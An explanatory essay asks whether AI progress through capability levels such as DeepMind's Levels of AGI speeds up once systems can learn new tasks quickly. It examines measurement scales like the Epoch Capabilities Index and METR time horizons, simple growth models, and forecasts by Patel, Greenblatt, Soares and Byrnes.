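# Does AI Progress Through Capability Levels Accelerate Once Systems Can Learn New Tasks Quickly?

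## Capability levels and the claim that learning speeds progress

AI researchers have proposed several scales that rank AI systems by ability, much as engineers rank self-driving cars. The best known, Levels of AGI, came out of Google DeepMind in 2023. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) presented the scale in *Position* and included two sentences on the speed of progress. They wrote that "the rate of progression between levels of performance and/or generality may be nonlinear", and that gaining the ability to learn new skills may particularly speed up progress toward the next level.

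They offered no evidence for this and no model of how it would work. They made the claim in two sentences that read as an aside, straight after a remark that a system which masters chemical engineering before ethical reasoning could be dangerous. They did treat speed as important elsewhere, warning that relations between states could become unstable if systems climb the levels faster than regulation or diplomacy can follow.

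As worded, the claim is also very hard to refute, because "may" is a weak commitment and a slowdown would be nonlinear too. Only a more precise version is worth testing, and it would have to specify what a level is, what counts as learning a new skill, and what shape the speed-up would have.

### The levels

The scale has two axes, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a given task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. Each level therefore has a narrow version and a general one.

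| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1, Emerging | equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
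| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5, Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

Morris and colleagues first called Level 4 "Virtuoso" and later renamed it. From Level 2 up, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. For example, a system's English writing is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

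A system's general rating is the minimum performance it reaches on most tasks. A Competent AGI must match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and it may be Expert or even Superhuman on some. "Levels of AGI" rated the leading language models of September 2023 as Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and factual accuracy, which made them Level 1 overall. These ratings are now three years old, and much stronger models have replaced the ones rated.

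*Levels of AGI* does not specify which tasks count toward "most tasks" or what share of them a system must pass. It mentions a 90% rule as an example but does not adopt it, and suggests only that the right share is very high and probably below 100%. The choice of share changes when a level counts as reached, and therefore the measured rate of progress. Suppose a line of systems reaches the median skilled adult on 55% of tasks one year, 75% the next and 95% the year after. A simple majority rule would date Competent AGI to the first year and a 90% rule to the third, for the same systems. The paper also provides no benchmark, so there are no agreed dates for reaching each level from which to calculate a speed. Tests of the claim have to use stand-ins, such as indices of benchmark scores or the length of task a model can finish.

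The scheme includes learning in its general column, whose definition covers "metacognitive tasks like learning new skills". Metacognition here means a system's handling of its own abilities, including knowing when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues call such abilities prerequisites for generality because developers cannot optimise a system in advance for every use people will find for it. A general system has to learn the remaining tasks by itself, which requires being able to choose a suitable way of learning.

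In this scheme, the ability to learn new tasks is part of what a general level measures, and it is also supposed to speed up progress to the next level. But a developer could train a model on thousands of tasks, one after another, until it passed most of a fixed test, and the model might still be poor at learning a new one. The proposed "living" benchmark, to which testers would keep adding new tasks, would reveal this weakness.

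### Where later frameworks put learning and memory

Google DeepMind returned to the subject in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Morris and two others from the earlier paper. The paper splits general intelligence into ten faculties and separates learning, which is acquiring knowledge and skills, from memory, which is retaining them. A system that recalls old facts but fails to update them has a learning problem, while one that takes in a new fact and later loses it has a memory problem. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that testers may struggle to tell the two apart.

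Their framework produces a profile across the ten faculties rather than a single level. The comparison group is now a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, so the "50th percentile" is generally easier to reach than in 2023, when it meant the median skilled adult. In a footnote, Burnell and colleagues observe that many current systems learn only during training or from the material they are given, and that a robust system should learn and retain new skills over time. They also found large gaps in the available tests of learning. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI* and offered prize money for new tests of five faculties, including learning.

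Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), an outside group, had already quantified the same deficit in *A Definition of AGI*. The paper divides the abilities of a well-educated adult into ten parts worth 10% each, following a standard psychological theory of human intelligence. Learning is not one of the ten parts, but most of it falls under long-term memory storage, which the paper describes as the capability to continually learn new information. A further 1%, "adaptation", falls under reasoning and tests whether a system can work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback alone.

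GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5, two years later, scored 57%. Both scored zero on memory storage and adaptation, so the 30-point gain came entirely from other abilities. On this scale, at least, fast progress did not require lasting learning, though two scores are too few to tell whether progress sped up or slowed down. Hendrycks and colleagues still call memory storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck. Developers work around it by giving models very long inputs, which take a lot of computation and, according to the paper, fail for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

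Equal weights are hard to reconcile with the idea that one ability is a bottleneck. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing new between sessions deserves to be called generally intelligent, however high its total score. Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede the point by saying that a system at 90% overall and zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. If learning does drive progress on everything else, a tenth of the score understates its importance for forecasting, though it may be a fair weight for measuring what a system can do today.

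### Kinds of learning

"The ability to learn new skills" covers at least three abilities that researchers name separately: learning to learn, in-context learning and continual learning. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) uses a textbook definition of learning, in which an algorithm learns if its performance at a task improves with experience. Its example is a biologist who has found three specimens of a new insect, 16, 12 and 15 cm long, and wants to predict the length of the next one.

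*Learning to learn*, or meta-learning, means getting better at learning itself, so that the learner gets more out of the next batch of data. Suppose the biologist has measured many other species. Average lengths across species centre on 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and individuals within a species vary around their average with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The plain average of the three specimens is 14.3 cm, but someone who knows these background facts should predict about 13.8 cm, because very large species are uncommon. In this example, the head start from background knowledge is small and fixed. It is worth a little less than half of one extra specimen, and once the biologist knows the background figures exactly, measuring more species adds nothing. Learning to learn therefore does not have to compound, although richer families of tasks can offer much bigger head starts.

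Meta-learning in machines usually has two layers, a fast one that adapts to the task at hand and a slow one that works across many tasks to tune the first. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) defines the result as an agent that improves on each new task more rapidly, on average, than on past tasks. This is a kind of acceleration, but it occurs from task to task within a single agent, whereas the claim in *Levels of AGI* concerns progress up a scale of broad ability. *Learning to reinforcement learn* also cautions that the learned procedure fits the family of tasks on which the network trained, and that its efficiency holds for tasks from that family. *Meta-Learning* (Vanschoren, 2018) uses the term more loosely, for any learning that draws on experience with other tasks.

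*In-context learning* is learning a task from material in the model's input, such as a few worked examples, without changing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). For example, someone can show a language model three invoices filed in an unusual format and ask it to file a fourth. Because the weights don't change, the model doesn't retain what it learned in the next session unless another part of the system stores it.

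*Continual learning* is learning that lasts. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) describes the traditional problem as how to learn task B without forgetting task A. Neural networks are prone to forgetting because new training can overwrite the weights that held the old skill. Researchers now also want systems to stay adaptive when conditions change and to accumulate experience over time, according to *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of the field.

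A compact formula from the CLE Team (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, helps to keep these apart:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is whatever the system stores outside them (notes, saved procedures), e is its latest experience, and U is the procedure that turns experience into changes. An agent can learn continually by changing θ, s or both. Most current agents change only s, so they combine in-context learning with stored notes. An agent can keep adding to s without changing U. If it does improve U, it gets better at improving, which the CLE Team treats separately and calls recursive self-improvement.

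"Acquiring" the ability to learn is an awkward phrase because it suggests that the ability arrives all at once. Language models could already pick up tasks from a few examples when Levels of AGI was published. The CLE Team sorts continual learning into five tiers, from agents that follow fixed rules about what to retain to agents that choose their own research problems. It places current products in the lowest tier, with signs of the next. If the ability arrives gradually, any speed-up it causes may also be gradual and may have no clear starting date.

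### Shapes of progress and three readings of the claim

Five simple patterns cover most of what people mean when they call progress nonlinear, or deny that it is. Each row below shows a made-up score at yearly intervals.

| Shape | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | add 10 every year |
| Exponential | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | double every year |
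| Superexponential | 10 | 20 | 80 | 640 | 10,240 | double once, then twice, then three times, and so on |
| Jump | 10 | 20 | 60 | 70 | 80 | add 10, with a single gain of 40 |
| Change of slope | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 70 | add 10 a year, then 20 a year |

In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time, while in superexponential growth each doubling takes less time than the one before. A jump raises the yearly gain for a single year, after which it returns to its earlier level. A change of slope raises the yearly gain permanently, and the date of the change is called the breakpoint. All of these labels depend on the scale. For example, exponential growth becomes a straight line when progress is measured in doublings instead of points.

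Given these shapes, the claim in Levels of AGI could mean three things. The *jump* reading is that better learning brings a batch of tasks within reach at once, and progress then returns to its old pace. This would fit the paper's wording, which refers only to "the next level". The *lasting-rate* reading is that the pace rises and stays higher, as in the change-of-slope row. The *rising-rate* reading is the strongest. It is that each gain in the ability to learn makes the next gain come sooner, so the pace keeps rising. On a scale that counts doublings, this is superexponential growth. Only the last two readings describe acceleration in the sense of a rate that rises and does not fall straight back.

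At first, nobody can tell the three patterns apart. If a yearly score has gone 10, 20, 30, 50, the last gain is twice the size of each earlier one, which fits all three. The next score will be 60 if the last gain was a one-time jump, 70 if the rate has risen for good, and 80 if the rate is still rising by the same step each year. Measurement error can easily hide differences of that size, so one fast year or one impressive new model is weak evidence for any one pattern over the others. Two years later the gaps are wider, with scores of 80, 110 and 170.

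## How the choice of scale changes the shape of progress

Whether AI progress is linear or accelerating depends on how progress is measured. Level numbers are not enough to answer the question, because they rank systems without fixing how far apart the levels are. Levels of AGI places Expert above Competent and Exceptional above Expert, but it does not make those two steps the same size. Race rankings have the same limitation, since first and second place may be a second apart while second and third are a minute apart. If a system climbs one level a year, its progress is linear only because the levels are numbered in equal steps from 1 to 5.

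The shape of progress on any score depends on the scale. Suppose the frontier score follows a curve y = f(t) that always rises. An analyst can replace each score with the date on which the frontier reached it. The new score is f⁻¹(y) = t, which is a straight line whatever the shape of the original curve, and every system keeps its place in the order. Other rescalings would make the same data bend upward or flatten out. A claim about acceleration therefore needs to name its scale and give some reason to think that equal distances on it represent equal amounts of what it measures.

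### Steady progress measured in human percentiles

As a hypothetical example, suppose that skill at some task follows a normal distribution among skilled adults, and that an AI system starts at the median and improves by one standard deviation a year. It takes 1.28 years to go from the 50th percentile (Competent) to the 90th (Expert), then 1.04 years to reach the 99th (Exceptional). Matching the best of a million people, a rough stand-in for Superhuman, takes about 2.4 years more. The dates at which the system reached each level would suggest a slight speed-up and then a marked slowdown, although it improved at the same rate throughout. The length of the last step also depends on the size of the comparison group, and would be about 1.4 years if only 10,000 people had the skill.

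| Year | Standard deviations above the median | Percentile | People at or above this skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 1 in 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 84.1 | 1 in 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 97.7 | 1 in 44 |
| 3 | 3 | 99.87 | 1 in 741 |
| 4 | 4 | 99.997 | 1 in 31,574 |

Progress is linear in the second column and slows sharply in the third. In the last column, the rarity of an equally skilled person grows by a factor of about 3 in the first year, then by 7, 17 and 43 in the next three years, so its growth is superexponential. Each column is useful. The percentile is the chance that the system outperforms a randomly chosen skilled adult, which might matter to an employer filling an ordinary job. The rarity might matter more to a laboratory that needs one exceptional researcher.

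### Scores on a single benchmark

Most AI benchmarks report the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. This scale runs from 0% to 100%, and the mix of easy and hard questions determines where in that range the score changes quickly. Scores published by the research organisation Epoch AI show this effect. OTIS Mock AIME imitates a school mathematics competition, while FrontierMath contains much harder problems. The second column gives each model's rating on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks.

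| Model | ECI | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath (2025 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | 7% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with extended reasoning | 140.6 | 69% | 7% |
| GPT-5, medium setting | 150.0 | 87% | 25% |

The two steps are about the same size on the ECI. On the school competition, however, the gains are 62 points and then 18, while on FrontierMath they are 6 and then 18. Had these three models come out a year apart, one chart would have shown progress slowing and the other would have shown it speeding up. (In fact the last two came out in the same week.)

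*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the gain in a model's benchmark score as an average of its gains at each level of difficulty, weighted by the share of the benchmark's questions at that level. The paper estimated question difficulty for 25 popular benchmarks and compared each with an even spread from easiest to hardest. For ten of them, matching the even spread would require moving questions by an average of at least 10% of the difficulty range. These benchmarks aren't necessarily bad, since an even spread is only a neutral default, but their scores give extra weight to progress at some difficulties.

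Gaps in difficulty between a benchmark's questions can also hide progress. Sun and colleagues proved that if a model improves only within a band of difficulty no wider than the benchmark's largest gap, the improvement can be invisible, however often testers repeat the test. A steadily improving line of models could therefore appear to stall in the gap and then leap when it reached the next cluster of questions. According to *A benchmark is a sensor*, a thousand questions of similar difficulty detect small differences in a narrow range, while a thousand spread widely cover a wider range but give noisier results at each point.

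### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

The ECI is meant to outlast any single benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which resembles item response theory, the statistics that testing bodies use to compare students who sat different exams. The formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

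C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's discrimination, which sets how steeply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. With α = 1, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 73%, two units above 88%, and three units above 95%. Equal steps in capability raise the score by 23, then 15, then 7 percentage points.

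Nobody observes C, D or α directly, so Ho and colleagues had a computer search for the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit can compare the difficulty of different benchmarks because some models took several of them. If models that score 90% on an old test score only 10% on a new one, the new one must be harder. The fit doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't assume a straight line over time. Epoch AI's *Overview* of the current index lists 41 benchmarks.

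The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. In the paper, Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older common-sense test, to zero, which puts GPT-5 at about 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI rescaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. These scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, this kind of rescaling doesn't affect whether progress appears to accelerate. A straight line stays straight, and a slope that doubles on one version doubles on the other.

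Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning that a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. The equal spacing comes from the logistic curve in the formula, but another curve fits the data about as well. Ho and colleagues tried a version in which scores rise in a straight line between 0% and 100%, and it explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, against 86.4% for the logistic curve. Going from 88% to 95% requires as large a gain in capability as going from 50% to 73% on the logistic curve, but less than a third as large a gain on the straight-line version.

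A single number also hides differences between fields. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involves images. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for some fields but scales each to match the general one. Its *Domain-specific ECI* cautions that the indices therefore cannot show which field has progressed faster over the long term.

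### How METR's time horizon is built

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit from outside AI, the working time of skilled people. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives an outline of the method. METR pooled three sets of mainly technical tasks, ranging from single steps that take a person a few seconds to research problems designed for eight hours of work. It ranked the tasks by how long human experts needed, so that an hour-long task counts as harder than a one-minute task. It then fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

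chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β sets the steepness, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. A made-up model with a one-hour horizon and a fairly typical-looking curve would complete 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be only about 12 minutes, so a time horizon means little without its success rate.

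This is the ECI formula again, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. METR fits the model in logarithms and converts the result back into minutes or hours. If log h rises by the same amount every year, h grows by the same factor every year. A horizon that starts at one hour and doubles every six months goes 1, 4, 16, 64 hours at yearly intervals, which is a straight line on a logarithmic axis and a steep curve on an ordinary one. If log h grows exponentially, h grows much faster than exponentially, which Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) calls double-exponential growth.

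The two indices are closely related in practice. Ho and colleagues found that h ≈ e^(3.69C − 4.58) predicted time horizons fairly well (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). When Epoch AI launched the ECI, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. At that rate, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would be about four doublings, or a factor of 16. A chart of the ECI can therefore show steady improvement while a chart of hours shows explosive growth, even though both describe much the same progress.

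### The objection that capability has no natural axis

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that neither of the two charts is right, because nobody has a scale on which each extra unit always means the same gain in capability. Someone who gets six out of ten on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. A score that loosely tracks ability is enough to rank people or models, but to compare the sizes of the gaps between them, the score must correspond almost exactly to the trait it measures, and that trait must correspond almost exactly to what people care about.

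Taking hours literally as a measure of capability has strange results, even though they look more natural than benchmark points. Lewis gives 50% horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to hours, that one update would be a bigger advance than all AI progress through Opus 4.5. The figures are noisy at this length, and on the 80% horizon the update is only about 40% as large as all earlier progress, but even that is hard to believe.

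Lewis suggests that part of the exponential comes from people rather than from AI. The time a person needs seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them, and a less able person takes some multiple of a more able person's time. For example, METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it hired to time tasks drawn from its codebase. A "two-hour task" therefore takes two hours only for a particular group of workers, and steady improvement in a model's ability would show up as exponential growth in the length of the tasks it can do, measured in those workers' hours. Someone interested in the value of the work may still have good reason to prefer hours, because employers pay for labour by the hour.

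Lewis's other argument bears more directly on acceleration. Both indices appear to speed up in 2024 (the ECI frontier has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, against 6 for non-reasoning models, according to Epoch AI), but he thinks the two speed-ups may share one artefact, in which case they would not be independent confirmations. Reasoning models arrived together with a wave of new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. The ECI formula corrects for this only if every benchmark follows the same curve, shifted or stretched. METR's tasks have a similar division, because most of the easiest quarter are very short single steps and most of the rest come from a separate collection of longer tasks. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steadily improving models will seem to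 speed up when they reach those tasks, and frontier models reached them at about the time of the apparent acceleration.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best, and Lewis calls it far from conclusive. An index based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration, which fits his account because WeirdML is a single benchmark with fairly low discrimination. Epoch AI offers another explanation. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on, and it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. To check how much the choice of benchmarks matters, Ho and colleagues refitted their index 100 times with random subsets of benchmarks, and the yearly gain mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 in their original units. This suggests that the result doesn't depend heavily on any one benchmark,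 but the check can't detect a bias that most recent benchmarks share.

A scale can be useful without measuring true capability if it predicts something people care about. Mercury and alcohol thermometers disagree slightly, but they were useful long before physicists had a theory of temperature. The ECI tracks METR's horizons better than a typical single benchmark does (R² of 0.85 against a median of 0.62), but this only shows that one set of tests predicts another, and the link to real work is looser. Over 2025 and 2026, horizons rose from about one hour to five, while the effect of AI on software engineers in METR's studies went from a 20% slowdown to perhaps a 20% speed-up, by Lewis's summary. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends quantities with units of their own, such as the profits an AI agent earns or how much faster people work with its help. Lewis also considers economic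 measures the least bad option, although they respond late and are affected by much besides AI.

### Which conclusions survive a change of scale

Rankings and dates stay the same on any scale that keeps the tasks in the same order. If a system first completed half of all eight-hour tasks in a certain month, changing the scale doesn't change that month. Lags also stay the same, so a laboratory that matches a rival's result five months later is five months behind whether the chart shows percentages, ECI points or hours. Comparisons over the same stretch of a scale hold too. If one system needs 1,000 examples to reach the median human score on a new game and its successor needs 100, rescaling the scores doesn't change the fact that the successor needed fewer examples. Evidence of this kind is especially useful for testing claims about learning.

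The shape of a progress curve depends on the choice of scale, and so does the truth of claims such as "the biggest leap yet" and "halfway to AGI". A slight upward bend is weak evidence of acceleration unless the scale has some independent justification, because a slight change of scale would remove the bend.

An abrupt bend is harder to attribute to the choice of scale. If a smooth function g converts each score y to a new scale, the new slope is g′(y) times the old one. The score is almost the same just before and just after a sudden break, so g′(y) is too, and it cancels in the ratio of the two slopes. A rate that suddenly doubles on one scale therefore doubles on every smooth rescaling. The result is less exact for real data, because new models arrive weeks or months apart and their scores are noisy. It also fails if the scale itself bends sharply at that score, so a possible seam in the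 tests casts more doubt on the 2024 acceleration than the general lack of a natural scale does.

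## Theory: what faster learning could do to progress between levels

If teaching a system a new task takes less effort, the same total effort adds more tasks to its range each year. Whether this produces a jump, a lasting rise in the rate of progress, or a rate that keeps rising depends on how the effort needed per task changes afterwards.

### How better learning could widen a system's range

The simplest mechanism is that each task would cost less to teach. Developers currently pay to teach many skills one at a time. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, describes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* a supply chain of companies that build practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. He recalls a dinner with a biologist whose job included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune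 cell). An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem that would be easy to train for. Patel thinks this reply misses why people are worth hiring. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and nobody will build a separate training pipeline for every small part of every job. A system that learned from a few corrections, as a new technician does, would make many such tasks worth teaching.

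Faster learning could produce a jump in progress. Suppose an office has 1,000 tasks and will pay up to $1,000 to teach a system any one of them. Teaching costs less than $1,000 for 300 tasks, between $1,000 and $10,000 for another 400, and more for the remaining 300. If better learning makes teaching each task ten times cheaper, 400 more tasks become worth teaching at once. After the system has learned them, progress slows again.

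*Transfer* means that learning earlier tasks reduces the training needed for later ones, as knowing Spanish helps with learning Portuguese. The size of the reduction depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose a system that has mastered 100 tasks needs 100 hours of training for the next one, 80 for general skills and 20 for details specific to that task. If the general part shrinks in proportion as the system masters more tasks, the total falls to 60 hours at 200 tasks, 40 at 400 and 30 at 800, but never below 20. With a fixed number of training hours per year, the system learns tasks at an increasing rate that levels off at five times the original. For transfer to keep accelerating progress, it has to reduce the task-specific part as well. Patel believes that people underrate how much of most jobs consists of skills specific to a company or a situation.

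Learning on the job moves learning from the developer's training runs into ordinary use. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) describes writing an essay with a language model one passage at a time. The model's first few suggestions were bad, and he rewrote them. By about the fifth paragraph it had picked up his preferences and become useful, but it lost all of this when the session ended. If systems kept such lessons, every hour of paid work would also train them, so the amount of training would grow with the number of customers.

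*Pooling* means that what one copy learns reaches all the others. A thousand copies of a model could in principle divide up the tax code, which trainee accountants must each learn for themselves. Patel reports researcher Beren Millidge's suggestion that specialised agents might do jobs and bring what they learn back to a central model, which would absorb it in batches. The gains depend on how much the copies' experience overlaps. Suppose a job has 10,000 possible lessons and each copy encounters a random 100 of them in a year. A hundred copies would learn about 6,300 lessons between them, and a thousand would learn practically all of them, so the next thousand would add almost nothing. Extra copies stay useful for longer if some lessons are much rarer than others.

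Pooling also has practical problems that this arithmetic leaves out. If one copy has spent a year on accounting and another has spent it on counselling, the changes to their weights may not combine well. Both will also have learned private details about clients, which the developer has to keep out of the shared model.

### A simple model of learning costs

The following model is only an illustration. Let n be the number of tasks a system has mastered, and suppose developers put the same effort into teaching it every year. The number of new tasks per year is then

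dn/dt = k·nᵃ

Here k combines the yearly effort with the basic cost of learning, and a measures how much the tasks already mastered cheapen the next one. If a = 0, every task costs the same. If a = 1, doubling the number of mastered tasks halves the cost of the next. Starting from n₀ tasks, the solution is n = n₀·e^(kt) when a = 1, and otherwise

n = [n₀^(1−a) + (1−a)·k·t]^(1/(1−a))

In each row below, the system starts with 100 tasks and initially learns at a rate of 20 a year, so k is 20, 2, 0.2 and 0.02 from top to bottom.

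| a | Cost of the next task after n quadruples | Year 0 | Year 3 | Year 6 | Year 9 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 100 | 160 | 220 | 280 | straight line |
| 0.5 | one half | 100 | 169 | 256 | 361 | speeds up, but less than exponentially |
| 1 | one quarter | 100 | 182 | 332 | 605 | exponential |
| 1.5 | one eighth | 100 | 204 | 625 | 10,000 | infinite at year 10 |

If a is above 1, n becomes infinite at a finite date. No real system does that, so the assumptions would have to fail before then, for example because the system ran out of tasks to learn.

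Suppose that a new method halves the effort needed to learn a task at the end of year 3 and nothing else changes, so that k doubles. With a = 0, the system goes from 20 tasks a year to 40 and stays there, reaching 280 tasks in year 6 and 400 in year 9, which is the lasting-rate reading. With a = 1, the doubling time drops from 3.5 years to 1.7 and stays there, which appears as a single change of slope on a logarithmic scale. A one-time improvement in learning, however large, doesn't change a. If effort and methods stay fixed, the number of tasks learned per year can keep rising only if a is above zero, meaning that tasks already learned reduce the effort needed to learn more. For each doubling to take less time than the last, a has to be above 1.

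However, effort has not stayed fixed. Patel estimates that the computation used to train the leading systems grows more than fourfold a year, and he doubts that this can continue past 2030. If k grows fourfold a year, the number of mastered tasks, n, accelerates even with a = 0. This acceleration therefore doesn't by itself show that learning some tasks makes others faster to learn, because increased spending could also explain it.

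Separate effects add up in the exponent a. Suppose transfer alone would give a = 0.5, companies deploy copies in proportion to the number of tasks the system can do, and pooled learning per year grows with the square root of the number of copies. Pooled learning then adds another 0.5, so a = 1 and growth is exponential, which neither effect would produce alone. If developers teach the easy tasks first, and the basic cost therefore rises with the square root of n, a falls back to 0.5.

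The effect on progress between capability levels depends on how far apart the levels are. At a = 0.5, going from 100 tasks to 200 takes 4.1 years, from 200 to 400 takes 5.9, and from 400 to 800 takes 8.3. If each level required twice as many tasks as the one below, each level would take longer to reach than the last, even though the system learned more new tasks every year. At a = 1.5, the same steps take 2.9, 2.1 and 1.5 years. The model also covers only the number of tasks a system can do. To move from Competent to Expert, a system has to do the same tasks better, and the 90th percentile may be much harder to reach than the 50th.

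### Learning on the job as the missing piece

In his June essay, Patel argues that people are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements with practice. He thinks language models can't do this and that written instructions are a poor substitute. He compares using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving notes on what went wrong to the next, who has never played. He expects "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models" once developers solve this problem. Copies of a model working throughout the economy would share what they learned, so one AI would in effect be learning every job at once. He thinks it might become a superintelligence quite rapidly, even without further progress in algorithms.

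Patel predicts a discontinuity in value, which can jump when ability doesn't. An assistant that handles 95% of a job still needs a person next to it, and a small improvement that covers the rest can save a whole salary. For ability, his argument best fits the lasting-rate reading, because pooled experience would be a new and continuing source of learning. The rate would keep rising only if greater skill brought in extra work, and extra lessons from that work, faster than the copies' experience came to overlap. Patel expects a good deal of overlap. He thinks the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot from their work and the next thousand less, and he wouldn't be surprised if the returns followed a power law in the number of copies. In the model above, if copies grow in proportion to tasks, a power below 1 makes growth speed up but stay slower than exponential, unless transfer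 makes up the difference.

Patel's argument also requires that a lack of lasting learning is what holds models back. In a reply below his essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagreed, saying he thought something else limited models on most useful tasks. In software engineering, for example, models then did worse than people given three hours to work, typically because the models were bad at acting independently or got confused. None of the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale came from memory storage, which is consistent with Greenblatt's view.

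Greenblatt did accept one version of the jump. He estimated that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime and expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, over 3,000 times as many. If a system learned as much from each example as the best people do, and used no more computation than a brain to do so, existing hardware would make it vastly superhuman almost at once. Both conditions are necessary, because a system that learned from few examples but needed a thousand times as much computation for each would lose nearly all of that advantage.

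### Skills that spread across many fields at once

Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), expects a more abrupt change, which he calls a "sharp left turn". He thinks a team will at some point build a system that generalises well enough to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without explicit training for its most skilled feats. His main worry is that the system's good behaviour would not carry over to these new situations along with its abilities, but only the claim about abilities concerns the speed of progress.

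The mechanism Soares proposes is a strong form of transfer. He argues that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and that those lessons rest on a simple logical structure, much as arithmetic underlies many separate facts about counting and sharing apples. He describes competence as a well that systems slide into once they come near enough. He also cites humans, who pulled sharply ahead of other animals on measures such as airspeed and cargo capacity. His account does not require self-improvement, since humans did this without being able to redesign their own brains.

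If Soares is right, progress would follow the jump reading on the generality axis, with many fields coming within reach over a short period. His argument doesn't predict the rate of progress after that. It requires that general lessons account for most of the effort of learning new fields, and that a system acquire most of those lessons together. The second condition is harder to defend. If each training task teaches a small part of the shared structure, later tasks gradually need less training, and progress rises gradually and then plateaus, as in the transfer example above. The image of a well suggests where systems end up, but not how abruptly they get there. Soares acknowledges that he is summarising his view here more than arguing for it. He says that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and that seeing systems pass certain capability thresholds without a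 sharp turn might too, although he doesn't specify the thresholds.

### A different learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies AI safety at the Astera Institute, expects the change to come from outside today's methods. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), he describes AI that works on the same principles as the brain and could start companies or invent science from scratch. The interviewer's example of this kind of learning is driving, which people pick up in a few hours of lessons. Byrnes no longer says that language models will plateau, because they keep improving in many ways, but he still thinks that they will never match a human brain in some respects and that they struggle more the further a task is from their training data.

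In 2025 Byrnes explained why he expects the transition to be abrupt. The outer layer of the human brain is roughly uniform and seems to run one general learning algorithm, which must be simple enough for a fairly small genome to specify. People learned farming, mathematics and rocketry with the same brain design. If researchers found such an algorithm, the system would learn each field itself, so they would not need a separate project for each one. Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years. He also guesses that a single gaming graphics card would be enough to train and run a human-level system.

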